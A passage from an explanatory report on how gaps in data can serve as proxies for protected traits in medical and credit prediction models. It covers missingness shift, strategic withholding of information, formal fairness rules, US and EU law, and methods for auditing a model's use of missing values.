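| Change in dementia diagnosis | 0.790 | 61% | 0.785 | 2% |
| Credit risk | 0.784 | 69% | 0.756 | 6% |
| Life expectancy | 0.982 | 56% | 0.959 | 17% |
| High blood pressure | 0.848 | 96% | 0.832 | 0.3% |

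Accuracy fell slightly for dementia and more for credit. Reliance was high in the blood pressure data partly because the survey measured different things in different years. Many of the measurements could replace one another, so the model could use one that was available for the person.

If a model's reliance is zero, the mask has no effect on its predictions, so the gaps in its inputs can't act as a proxy. Filling gives a weaker guarantee, because a model may be able to detect the filled values. But Stempfle and colleagues measured reliance and accuracy, not differences between groups, and avoiding gaps could create another problem. The penalty favours features that are always recorded. When the researchers raised it far enough in the life expectancy data, the tree used region instead of adult mortality, which was missing in about 10% of records. In records about people, the fields that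 are nearly always complete often include age, sex and address. A model that avoids blood tests because they are sometimes missing might rely more on a patient's neighbourhood, which could be a better proxy for race than the gaps were.

Avoiding missing values also helps little when they are missing at random and independently of everything else. If a model uses a feature for everyone and 30% of its values are missing, at least 30% of the model's predictions rely on a missing value. When a gap predicts the outcome, avoiding it discards useful information, and the researchers expect that missing-value indicators may then do better.

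### Matching the remedy to the cause

When data are missing because patients had limited access to care, the organisation should usually leave out the indicators that mark values as missing. If missingness is unrelated to illness within each group, these indicators mainly help the model infer which group a patient belongs to. Filling the gaps with estimates based on the patient's group can be more accurate in this case, but the analyst needs to check that the model can't infer the protected trait from the filled values.

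Filling gaps cannot restore what the missing tests would have shown. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, deleted 10% of the values for men in Adult and White defendants in COMPAS, and 10%, 50% or 70% of the values for women and Black defendants. They then filled the gaps with the most common value and estimated the best accuracy that any classifier could reach while keeping error rates similar across groups. That accuracy fell as the difference between the groups' rates of missing values grew. When tests are missing because access is limited, the better remedy is therefore to test more people, and when credit files contain too little information, it is to collect more.

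If staff follow a guideline based on recorded symptoms when deciding whom to test, those symptoms are a sound basis for filling in missing test results. A decision tree that avoids using missing values also works well here, because it can learn to follow the guideline. Neither method helps much if the guideline overlooks symptoms typical of women, since few women with those symptoms will have been tested.

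Flagging missing values is most useful when professionals decide whom to test based on information they don't record. It requires a label that doesn't depend on the same test, such as death in hospital. If untested patients are labelled healthy, a model with these flags will learn to associate a missing test with not having the disease, so the developer needs to correct the labels first, for example with Chang and Wiens's method.

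Refusals are harder to handle. Filling assumes that people who refuse to answer resemble those who answer, while flagging treats people who merely distrust the organisation the same as people with something to hide. Flagging can also reward people for withholding information, and *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* warns that they may do so if the model treats a blank better than their true answer. If the organisation can do without the question, dropping it avoids these problems.

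People to whom a question doesn't apply need their own category in the data. The same paper gives the example of a health survey in which people who haven't been ill skip a question about how quickly they got care. Filling in an answer would invent care they never received. The category may still reveal a protected trait, as "no second caregiver" does in the school survey, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other feature. When an organisation has lost values, for example because a misspelt surname prevented a match between databases, the records need repairing. If that is impossible, it makes sense to fill the gaps without flagging them, because the misspelling is unrelated to the patient's health.

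The gaps in a single column can have several of these causes, and analysts often can't tell them apart from the data. Jeanselme and colleagues recommend asking how the gaps arose, stating the assumptions and then comparing each group's results under several methods of handling the gaps. In the literature review they cite, only 24% of machine-learning papers on clinical applications examined how their handling of missing data affected their conclusions.

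## When recording habits change

A model that uses gaps in the data has learned how an institution keeps records, as well as what its patients or customers are like. A hospital can abruptly change whom it tests while its patients stay the same. Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, give several reasons for such changes: a test gets cheaper, clinical guidelines change, or the model itself alters how staff collect data.

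*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a regional healthcare provider in the United States whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. National data put the share of adults in the region with at least one dose much higher, between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium, and nobody had told the provider. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the share marked as vaccinated would jump without any change in patients' health.

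### Missingness shift

Zhou and colleagues call this a missingness shift. They define it for features and outcomes, and the definition extends easily to a protected trait. The true values X, the outcome Y and the trait A have the same joint distribution in training and in use, but the process that produces gaps differs:

P_train(X, Y, A) = P_use(X, Y, A), but P_train(M | X, Y, A) ≠ P_use(M | X, Y, A)

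Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and 100 in each group die. Doctors order a lactate test mostly for patients who look seriously ill, but they recognise serious illness less often in group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Died, had the test | 80 | 60 |
| Died, no test | 20 | 40 |
| Survived, had the test | 180 | 90 |
| Survived, no test | 720 | 810 |

A model whose only input is whether each patient had the test predicts a 34% risk of death for tested patients (140 of 410) and a 3.8% risk for untested patients (60 of 1,590).

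If the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, every patient gets a score of 34%, although only 10% still die. If staff give extra attention to anyone who scores above 20%, false alarms rise from 180 to 900 in group 1 and from 90 to 900 in group 2. The increase is larger in group 2 because more of its patients had gone untested. If a shortage stopped all testing instead, everyone would score 3.8% and staff would miss all 200 patients who die. Of these misses, 80 in group 1 and 60 in group 2 would be new, because doctors had been better at spotting serious illness in group 1.

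A model that also used the test results would make smaller errors, since most of the newly tested patients would have normal lactate. But it would have learned what a normal result means from patients whose doctors were worried enough to order the test, so it would probably still overestimate the risk.

The error comes from two of the three terms in the formula for an untested patient's risk:

P(Y = 1 | M = 1) = P(M = 1 | Y = 1) × P(Y = 1) / P(M = 1)

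The overall death rate, P(Y = 1), doesn't depend on testing here. The other two terms do, so the risk associated with a gap changes whenever new testing habits at the hospital alter the ratio between those terms.

Making a field compulsory can have a similar effect. In the MathWorks scorecard, applicants whose employment status was "unknown" got 28 fewer points than those who were "employed". Suppose the lender makes the question compulsory, and everyone who would have been "unknown" turns out to have a job. Their predicted odds of repayment rise by almost half, but they are no more likely to repay. The group that had more unknown answers gets more of the extra loans, and probably more of the resulting defaults.

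### Shifts that leave the best prediction unchanged

Some missingness shifts do no harm in theory. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best prediction from a given record stays the same if the model receives the mask and gaps are completely random or depend only on features recorded for everyone. Rockenschaub and colleagues extend this to gaps that are MAR both before and after the shift. The guarantee does not hold if gaps are MNAR at either time or depend on the outcome when the model is in use.

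Under the conditions of these proofs, knowing which values are missing adds no information about the outcome beyond what the observed values contain. The guarantee therefore covers the cases where using the pattern of missing data would improve a model's predictions least.

Deleting a protected trait from a model's inputs can take away the guarantee. In the invented hospital with unequal rates of illness, a model without the group as an input scored untested patients higher than tested ones, only because fewer patients in group 2 had the test. If the hospital then raises group 2's testing rate from 50% to group 1's 80%, a missing test no longer gives any information about group or illness, and the correct score from a model without the group is 20% for everyone. The old model still scores untested patients higher, so group 2's average score falls from 21% to 19%, further from its true rate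 of 30%. A model with the group as an input would still give the correct scores of 10% for group 1 and 30% for group 2.

Real models can also perform worse after shifts that are harmless in theory. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained neural networks on 100,000 simulated records with half of the values missing, then tested them on records with a quarter missing. A network that received the mask was generally a little less robust than one that used multiple imputation without it, and it did particularly badly when gaps were MNAR and features were weakly correlated. When trained with a quarter of the values missing and tested with half missing, however, both kinds of network did better than those trained with half missing, which may be because fuller records helped them learn to fill gaps.

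The vaccination records are harder to handle because they have no mask to show which entries are missing. A patient without a vaccination mark may be unvaccinated, or may have had a dose that nobody recorded. Zhou and colleagues show that when recording habits change, the best prediction can change too, even if the gaps are completely random. Suppose two fields record the same fact, but staff nearly always fill in only the second. A linear model learns to rely on the second field. If staff switch to the first, the model does no better than guessing the average for everyone. In another of their examples, a model can do worse than that by any margin.

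The correction relies on the ratio of the new recording rate to the old one. If the share of patients marked as vaccinated doubles and the true share hasn't changed, the provider must be recording twice as large a fraction of vaccinations, even though nobody knows either fraction. For a linear model, these ratios and unlabelled records from the new setting are enough to calculate the best new weights. In a simulation with two fields for the same fact, the correction cut the average squared error from 1.26 to 0.19, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of 1. An uncorrected XGBoost model had an error of 0.17, so a flexible model didn't need the correction in this case.

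The correction failed on real intensive care records. A model trained at one hospital to predict death within 48 hours had an AUC of 0.593 at another, and the two versions of the correction lowered it to 0.540 and 0.555. Zhou and colleagues point out that the hospitals probably differed in more than their missing data, and that doctors may choose tests based on a patient's condition, which would violate the assumption that gaps are random.

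*MIRRAMS* (2025) hides extra values during training to prepare a model for unfamiliar patterns of gaps. It doesn't assume a particular mechanism behind the gaps, but hiding an unsuitable share of values can make predictions worse. Stempfle and colleagues acknowledge that changes in recording habits can also affect models that avoid missing values. For example, a decision tree that uses a brain scan only after a poor cognitive test depends on clinics continuing to order scans that way.

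### Missingness indicators in clinical use

Much of the evidence for indicators rests on the assumption that recording habits stay the same. In *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022) simulated 864 combinations of conditions, each with one predictor that was sometimes missing and one that was always recorded. They kept the cause of the gaps the same between development and use, but compared models whose users could leave values blank with models that required complete data.

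Indicators usually made little difference. They helped most when gaps depended on the outcome and users could leave values blank. Predictions were then even better than with complete data. But if gaps depended on the outcome and users had to supply every value, indicators made predictions worse, and the models underestimated the average risk.

*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of patients with a severe brain injury, who often can't tell doctors which medicines they take. A blank medication field is therefore a sign of injury, and a model with a missingness indicator learns to lower the predicted risk of patients whose medication is on record. If the hospital then gets everyone's medication from pharmacies, the model applies that reduction to all patients, including those who can't speak. Requiring complete data is itself a missingness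 shift.

Van Smeden, Groenwold and Moons (2020) urge caution for this reason in *A cautionary note on the use of the missing indicator method*. According to Sisk and colleagues, they argue that using a missing-data indicator adds the assumption that the cause of the gaps stays stable, which is doubtful for routine health records because testing habits vary between providers and over time.

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, shows how large the effect can be. A family doctor may not measure cholesterol in patients who seem to have a low risk of heart disease, so a blank is a good sign. Groenwold simulated 20,000 people with one predictor of this kind, missing for about half of them, and trained a model with an indicator. The model was then applied to another 20,000 people, under four patterns of recording:

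| Recording when the model is used | AUC | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.699 | About right |
| Everyone measured | 0.663 | 10 points too high |
| A random half measured | 0.541 | 2 points too low |
| Nobody measured | 0.500 | 15 points too low |

Multiple imputation without an indicator had an AUC of only 0.622 when recording stayed the same, but 0.663 when a random half were measured. The second figure is probably too favourable. It matches the result with no missing values, apparently because the imputation used the outcome, which a doctor wouldn't know when making a prediction.

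Despite these cautions, indicators improve predictions when gaps are informative and recording is stable. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, the study of infections from central lines, ranked methods with indicators first, according to its abstract, although the differences were small and the researchers warned about changes over time. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* reports that indicators help more as gaps become more informative. But Rockenschaub and colleagues found that, after an MNAR shift, ignoring the gaps helped most when they had been highly informative, so the gaps that improve a model most can also harm it most when recording changes.

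Leaving out the mask, the record of which values are missing, only partly solves the problem. Catoire and colleagues distinguish the risk given a patient's observed values from the risk given those values and the mask. A correct estimate of the first is unaffected by a change in recording habits, but it generally requires stronger assumptions about the missing data. The second is easier to estimate and more accurate while recording habits stay the same.

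Groenwold suggests that doctors may keep their testing habits if software calculates the risk in the background, but are likely to change them if they fill in a score chart that lists the predictors. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) allowed the cause of missing values to change between development and validation. They recommend that developers first decide whether users may leave blanks. If so, developers should use the same imputation method to build and validate the model; if not, they should use multiple imputation at both stages wherever values are missing.

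### Withholding information

A model can also change the records it depends on. Applicants have a reason to leave a field blank if doing so gets them a better score than the true answer would. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of American college applicants who take both the SAT and the ACT admission tests and report only the better score. A college can't distinguish them from applicants who took only one.

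The researchers tested this on four credit datasets, using four features from each. They balanced the numbers of good and bad applicants, so guessing would be right half the time, and deleted 20% of values at random to represent genuinely missing information. They then let applicants hide any value if this would get them approved. The table shows accuracy when applicants reported everything they had and when they hid values strategically.

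| Dataset | Separate models for each pattern of gaps: honest | Strategic | Gaps filled with typical values: honest | Strategic | Resistant method: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.8% | 54.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 79.2% |
| Germany | 63.1% | 50.8% | 66.3% | 58.0% | 63.9% |
| Poland | 67.0% | 51.1% | 71.4% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Taiwan | 66.5% | 59.0% | 67.0% | 61.8% | 64.8% |

Filling gaps doesn't remove the incentive to leave information out, because someone with a low income gains if the lender fills the blank with the average. In the Australian data, leaving information out made little difference because the filled values mostly counted against the applicant. These results are close to a worst case, since they assume everyone knows the model exactly and exploits it perfectly.

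The resistant method trains several small models, each of which rejects anyone who leaves one of its required fields blank. The method approves an applicant if at least one model does. Hiding a value can only reduce the number of models that might approve the applicant, so nobody gains by it.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people whose information is genuinely missing, and that this may be unfair to groups with more missing data. They compare these people to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. They consider this harm partly unavoidable, because if one applicant could get approved by leaving every field blank, anyone could.

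But doing nothing can hurt the same people. Suppose a lender asks for bank statements. One hundred applicants have no account and a 10% risk of default, and another hundred have statements that reveal a 40% risk. If the model treats a missing statement as a 10% risk, the second hundred will withhold theirs. Of the 200 applicants without a statement, 50 default, so a retrained model gives all of them a 25% risk. That is still too low for the applicants who hid their statements, and it is now too high for those without accounts.

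### Low scores and fewer tests

Doctors can also change what gets recorded. Groenwold describes a feedback loop in which a doctor who learns that cholesterol predicts heart disease measures it in more patients. A measurement then no longer shows that the doctor was worried, but the model still treats it as a sign of higher risk, so it overestimates the risk of patients who would once have gone untested. The same error occurs when a hospital starts testing everyone.

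A model can also discourage testing. In the hospital where doctors order lactate tests, 20 of the patients who die in group 1 and 40 in group 2 have no test, and the model gives them all a risk of 3.8%. Suppose doctors used to reassess untested patients the next day and order a test for half of those who would otherwise die. If they now skip this for anyone scoring below 5%, 10 patients in group 1 lose a test that might have saved them, as do 20 in group 2, the group whose illness doctors already overlooked.

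In other cases the model may add nothing. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* warns that a model's score can just reflect a suspicion that a doctor has already acted on, and gives a sepsis model as an example. Ordering a test raises the patient's score, which then alerts the doctor who ordered it. If no doctor suspects sepsis, the patient gets neither the test nor the alert.

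Retraining can correct these errors if the label is death in hospital, because a new model can learn that a missing value now goes with a higher risk of death. But if the label comes from the test itself, retraining can reinforce the feedback loop that Chang and colleagues warn about.

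## Specifying which gaps a model may use

The instruction "Do not use protected traits" rules out a column for race or sex, but a developer still has to decide how the model may use missing values. For example, the developer must decide whether the model may lower a patient's estimated risk because nobody ordered a blood test, or deduct points because an applicant left income blank. The answer depends on why the value is missing, so a workable rule must address each field separately.

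### Four questions about a blank

For each field that can be blank, the developer can ask:

- Why is the value missing?
- Who decided to leave it out, or whose actions caused the gap?
- Does that reason bear on the outcome the model predicts?
- Would the gap still predict the outcome if every group had equal access to tests, credit or whatever else produces the value?

The last question is the most useful for exposing a proxy. In the invented hospital with unequal rates of illness, for example, a missing test would predict nothing if the hospital tested both groups equally.

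**An unordered blood test.** Suppose doctors are worried about 300 of the 1,000 patients in each of two groups and want a lactate test for them. Of these patients, 20% die, compared with 2% of the rest. Group 1 gets all 300 tests, but Group 2 gets only 150 because its laboratory closes at night.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| Not tested, doctor saw no need | 1,400 | 28 | 2% |
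| Not tested, laboratory closed | 150 | 30 | 20% |

A model with a single missingness indicator gives all 1,550 untested patients a risk of 3.7%, which is far too low for the 150 patients in group 2 who missed a test their doctors wanted. The model may use "doctor saw no need", because the doctors' decisions would still predict who dies if both laboratories stayed open. It should receive "laboratory closed" as a separate category, and a hospital can often create that category by looking for orders without results. Goel and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations design their data collection to capture more of what human decision-makers know.

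Equal laboratory hours wouldn't help if doctors overlooked serious illness more often in group 2. "Doctor saw no need" would then also partly reflect a patient's group, and the developer would have to check whether it predicts death equally well in both groups.

When an applicant chooses to leave **income undisclosed**, the lender can't tell whether they are hiding a low income, distrust the lender or fear that it will hold public assistance against them. Only a low income bears directly on repayment. Goel and colleagues point out that when people withhold a value because of the value itself, no method can recover its true distribution from the data. Any points the lender gives for a missing income therefore rest partly on a guess about why people withhold it, so it is better to ask again, or accept other evidence such as bank statements, before scoring the application.

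**A missing credit history** is often nobody's choice. The applicant may never have wanted to borrow, or earlier lenders may have refused. The gap is mostly a lack of evidence about repayment, but it can still predict default, sometimes because of what the lender does. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe a bank with a carefully checked approval model and an older pricing model that sets interest rates partly from credit scores. Higher rates make loans harder to repay, so if the bank charges more to people without a score, more of them will default, and the next model will learn that a missing score predicts default. Fawkes and colleagues found that 85% of the benchmark datasets they examined were open to distortion by policies of this kind.

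Equal access to credit would also change who has no credit history. A larger share would be people who had never wanted a loan rather than people lenders had turned away, so the current default rate among people without a history is a poor guide. The lender should not deduct points for a missing history, and should look for other evidence of repayment.

An applicant may have chosen a career break, or an employer or an illness may have forced it. A long break can matter if skills go out of date, but an employer can test those skills directly. Even a measured link between breaks and poor performance should be treated with caution, because performance is often measured by reviews, which Fawkes and colleagues note are often discriminatory. If everyone had equal access to affordable childcare, breaks would be a weaker sign that an applicant is a mother, but no better a sign of whether she can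 do the job. A hiring model should therefore use total experience and current skills, and ignore the gap.

A filter that rejects everyone with a career break also prevents the employer from finding out whether the filter works, because those applicants never get an interview score or a performance record. Goel and colleagues studied hiring in stages, where this happens to everyone rejected early. Under their assumptions, a company can learn from the people who got through how a CV and an interview together predict success, but it can't learn what the whole pool of applicants was like.

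### Turning the answers into formal rules

The simplest formal rule requires the prediction to be independent of the mask:

P(Ŷ | M) = P(Ŷ)

People with and without a given gap must then receive the same distribution of scores. This is a poor definition of not using a gap, because a model can break the rule without using the gap. In the hospital with unequal rates, a model that uses only group, and never receives the mask, gives untested patients an average score of 24.3% and tested patients 17.7%, because more of the untested patients belong to group 2. To comply, the model would have to use the mask to cancel the difference.

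A better rule compares people who differ only in what somebody recorded. Let X stand for the complete record, including group and the true values behind the blanks:

P(Ŷ | M, X) = P(Ŷ | X)

Two people with the same true values must now get the same score, whichever values are missing. This rule allows the model that uses only group membership, but it forbids any model from using a skipped test as evidence of the doctor's judgment.

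However, the rule is stricter than it looks, because it prevents the model from using any field that might be missing. Take two patients who are identical except that one has a lactate of 1.0 and the other 4.0. If neither has been tested, the model can't distinguish them and must give both the same score. Under the rule, testing them must not change their scores, so they must still get the same score once the model has both results. The model therefore can't use lactate at all if any patient might go untested.

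A practical compromise is to let the model use measured values, and to score a blank as the average of the scores the person would get with each plausible value:

score with a blank = Σ P(missing value | observed values) × score with that value

In the earlier table of 1,000 invented patients, 30% of those with high lactate and 5% of those with low lactate died, and a quarter of the recorded results were high. If the same proportion is right for untested patients, the compromise gives them a score of 11.25%, but only 2% of them died. The score is too high because it leaves out what the doctors knew when they skipped the test. The method also needs a believable distribution for the missing values, which is not available when income is undisclosed.

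### Allowing some causes and forbidding others

Path-based rules use a causal graph to say which routes from a protected trait to a prediction are acceptable. The strictest version, counterfactual fairness, allows none. Fawkes and colleagues write it as a probability that must equal zero:

P(Ŷ(A = 1) ≠ Ŷ(A = 0)) = 0

Ŷ(A = 1) is the prediction a person would receive if they belonged to one group, and Ŷ(A = 0) is the prediction they would receive if they belonged to the other. Changing a person's group also changes everything that group affects. The hospital with unequal rates tests 80% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. If its model's only input is whether a patient had the test, changing patients' group would change the score of at least 30% of them.

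A less strict rule forbids only certain routes to the mask. In the lactate example, the developer might forbid the route from group to laboratory hours to the mask, but permit the one from symptoms to the doctor's decision to the mask. The test is whether predictions would change if group 2 had group 1's laboratory hours and everything else stayed the same. The 150 patients who missed their tests would then have them. With a single indicator, their predicted risk would rise from 3.7% to 20%, so the model breaks the rule. With separate categories for "doctor saw no need" and "laboratory closed", their predicted risk was already 20% and wouldn't change.

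The rules disagree even about the simplest models of the hospital with unequal rates:

| Rule | Model uses only the gap | Model uses only group | Everyone scores 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the mask | Breaks | Breaks | Passes |
| Independent of the mask, given the complete record | Breaks | Passes | Passes |
| No route from group through the gap | Breaks | Passes | Passes |
| No route from group at all | Breaks | Breaks | Passes |

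None of the rules about gaps replaces a ban on using the trait directly. A model that uses only group passes two of them.

Path-based rules fit the four questions best because they can treat two causes of the same blank differently. They also require the most knowledge, since the developer needs a causal graph. Goel and colleagues warn that reversing a single arrow in the graph can change what can be learned from the data. For example, a simple estimate may or may not be reliable depending on whether test scores cause success or merely reflect a skill that causes it.

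Even a correct rule can fail if the developer checks it on the wrong people. Goel and colleagues deleted the Adult and COMPAS training records that a simple model had rated least likely to have the favourable label. Similarly, a bank has no repayment data for people it refused. They then trained an algorithm designed to equalise false positive rates. On COMPAS, the groups' false positive rates differed by 0.2 percentage points in the remaining training records and by 6.1 points in a complete test set. On Adult, the differences were 0.7 and 7.3 points.

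Someone also has to choose which routes to forbid. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that programmers already make such choices using their own intuitions about race, with little direction from the law. Writing down the permitted routes lets other people see the choice and object to it, though the choice remains just as political.

### When a ban hurts the group it protects

Forbidding a model from using a gap can harm the group with more gaps. Suppose the hospital with unequal rates can give extra attention to 700 of its 2,000 patients. If the model may use the gap, the hospital chooses the 700 untested patients. If not, every patient has the same score and the hospital has to choose at random.

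| Patients chosen | Sick patients reached in group 1 | Sick patients reached in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone without a test | 20 of 100 | 150 of 300 |
| 700 at random | 35 of 100 | 105 of 300 |

Under the ban, 45 sick people in group 2 lose their extra attention, and the hospital reaches fewer sick people overall. The gap was a proxy, but the model was using it to direct help to the group that needed it. Gaps that reflect doctors' judgment can help too. In the MIMIC-III records, missingness indicators lowered the false negative rate for Black patients.

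One reply is that this benefit depends on the unfairness continuing. If the hospital raises group 2's testing rate to 80% and keeps the old model, it will again reach only 105 of group 2's sick patients, no more than it would by choosing patients at random. A hospital that knows group 2 is sicker can find more of group 2's sick patients by testing that group.

The effect also reverses when a high score leads to a refusal. Suppose a lender has the same numbers, with credit scores in place of tests and default in place of illness, and must refuse 700 applicants. Refusing everyone without a score would turn away 350 people in group 2 who would have repaid, while refusing people at random would turn away 245, so the ban protects group 2 in this case.

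The objection is therefore strong when a high score leads to help but weak when it leads to a refusal. A hospital could reasonably let a model use a gap that partly reflects group membership, as long as this brings more care to people who need it and the hospital reviews the permission whenever testing changes. It is much harder to defend a lender's use of a gap that predicts only because it reflects group membership.

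### US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because someone's income comes from public assistance. For decades Regulation B, which implements the Act, applied disparate impact to lending through an "effects test" that did not depend on the lender's intentions. A practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group was lawful only if it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful alternative could not reasonably have met as well. A court could have applied this test to the points a credit score assigned to a missing value, whether the lender or its software had chosen them.

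In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The new official commentary prohibits neutral criteria only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of those characteristics.

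This covers a lender that penalises missing credit histories in order to keep out Black applicants, but not a model that learned the same penalty from data without anyone intending it. It is less clear whether it covers a lender that discovers a gap is predictive only because it correlates with race, and keeps using it because it is profitable. The CFPB declined to say what evidence would prove intentional discrimination and left that to the courts.

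Opponents had argued that the effects test matters most for automated models, where intent is hardest to prove. The CFPB answered that the Act's wording covers only intentional discrimination, and that the test could push lenders to consider race and make it harder to use AI to expand credit. Whether or not the CFPB reads the Act correctly, missing data supports the opponents' practical point, because a model can turn a blank into a proxy without anyone intending it, leaving no intent to prove in court.

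The new wording also covers proxies that a lender uses to help a group. The commentary still gives "credit inexperience" as an example of why people might need a special lending programme, so a lender may design one for people with little credit history. But a for-profit lender can no longer use race or sex to decide who is eligible, and deliberately using a thin credit file as a substitute for race could break the rule.

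The change took effect on July 21, 2026, and is being challenged in two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began the first in May. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the second, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and community group filed on October 29.

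Other laws may still apply to an unintended proxy. As the CFPB acknowledges, the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under federal employment law, which could apply to a filter for career breaks. A 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to move away from such claims, but it can't change those statutes. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the lenders' association considers the rule a push towards race-conscious decisions.

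### US health care

A 2024 rule covers "patient care decision support tools", including models that predict a patient's risk, in health programmes that receive federal money (Federal Register, 2024). It forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the use of these tools, and requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure" any of those traits (AGORA, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). Providers must then try to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify (CustomsMobile, 2024).

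A missing lactate result does not measure race in any ordinary sense, even if it is more common in one group, so the duty to identify and fix risky tools probably doesn't cover a gap used as a proxy. The general ban might, particularly if a hospital knew the gap was serving as a proxy and kept using the tool. It is less certain whether the ban covers unintended effects, because it enforces a statute that borrows from older civil rights laws, and the CFPB notes that appeals courts disagree about whether some of those laws allow disparate-impact claims.

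The US health department suggests that providers ask vendors which input variables their tools use, as one of the reasonable efforts they can make to comply. The answer would reveal a column for race, and perhaps a missingness indicator. But it could easily fail to reveal that a decision tree sends patients with no lactate result down a separate branch, because the only input listed would be "lactate".

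A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only to the extent that they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The ruling did not strike down the section on decision support tools, and the other provisions remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, on data governance, comes closer to addressing missing values directly. It requires developers of high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take measures against those biases. They must also identify data gaps that prevent them from complying with the Act. Their data must be representative and, as far as possible, complete for its purpose.

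These duties don't depend on intent. EU equality law also prohibits some neutral practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage without good justification, so developers should look for bias from gaps that a model has learned to use as proxies. Article 10 regulates how developers prepare and check data, but it doesn't list which inputs a model may use. A developer could meet the demand for completeness by filling every blank, although a model can often still detect the filled values.

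The duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The requirements for lending and hiring systems now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates start on August 2, 2028.

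## Auditing a model for its use of gaps

An organisation that has decided which gaps a model may use still needs to test whether the model uses others. This takes more than one test, because missing values can reveal a person's group without affecting any score, and they can also affect scores for reasons unrelated to group. The auditor needs the trained model, the code that fills or flags missing values, and records that include the protected trait. Some tests also require retraining the model.

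The three invented hospitals show what each audit test can detect. All three test group 2 less often than group 1. The two groups have equal rates of illness at one hospital and unequal rates at another. At the third, the rates are equal, but staff record illness only in patients they test, so some illness goes unrecorded.

### Six tests in order

The auditor starts by counting the missing values in every field for each group, including entries that stand for a blank, such as a category called "unknown". A difference between groups means that the gap could act as a proxy. The auditor also counts recorded outcomes. In the hospital with unrecorded illness, none of the 700 untested patients has a recorded illness, which suggests that the label depends on the test.

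Next, the auditor trains a separate model to predict the trait from the mask alone, which can find combinations of gaps that reveal group membership even when no single field does. The auditor then predicts the trait from the deployed model's other inputs, first without the mask and then with it. If the AUC rises, the mask adds information about group membership. If it doesn't, the other inputs already contain that information, and removing the mask would do little to hide the trait. An organisation that deleted its indicators should also try predicting the trait from the filled values. These tests show what the deployed model could have learned about group membership, but not whether it uses that information.

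An auditor can test how a model uses gaps by changing which values are missing and comparing the scores. The most realistic change is to delete a recorded value, run the organisation's own code for handling gaps, and score the person again. Individual scores may change because the model has lost a measurement. But if the model is accurate on average and treats the gap as neutral, these changes roughly cancel out across people, so the average change shows how the model uses the gap itself.

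The auditor can also shuffle the indicators, giving each patient another patient's set. In the hospital with unequal rates, this changes the groups' average scores from 19% and 21% to 20% each. With unrecorded illness, they go from 16% and 10% to 13% each. Shuffling shows how much of the difference in scores comes from the indicators. But it also creates impossible records, such as a patient with a measured lactate that the indicator marks as missing, and a model may respond to those erratically.

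A change in scores doesn't show why the gap matters. To find out, the auditor retrains the model with the trait as an extra input and repeats the deletion test. The effect of a missing test disappears at the hospital with unequal rates, where the gap stood in for group, but remains at the hospital with unrecorded illness. The auditor should look for any change in this effect, not only a decrease, because it can also reverse. When doctors at the hospital with unequal rates choose whom to test slightly better than chance, a missing test raises the score by 2.6 points if the model lacks group as an input and lowers it by 4 or 5 points if group is included.

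Retraining can also change a model by chance. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied audits that choose between several methods of reducing bias. Hiding some people's race and sex from those methods changed the choice in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different records, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, an auditor who adds a trait to a model should first retrain it several times without the trait, to see how much the effect of a gap varies by chance.

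The auditor then compares scores with outcomes in each group, separately for people with and without the value. When the rates are unequal, untested patients' scores are too high in group 1 and too low in group 2. When illness goes unrecorded, the scores match the recorded labels perfectly, so the hospital can discover the error only by testing some of the patients it would normally leave untested. If 20% of these patients are ill, a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one case. Estimating how many cases the hospital misses in each group takes a larger sample.

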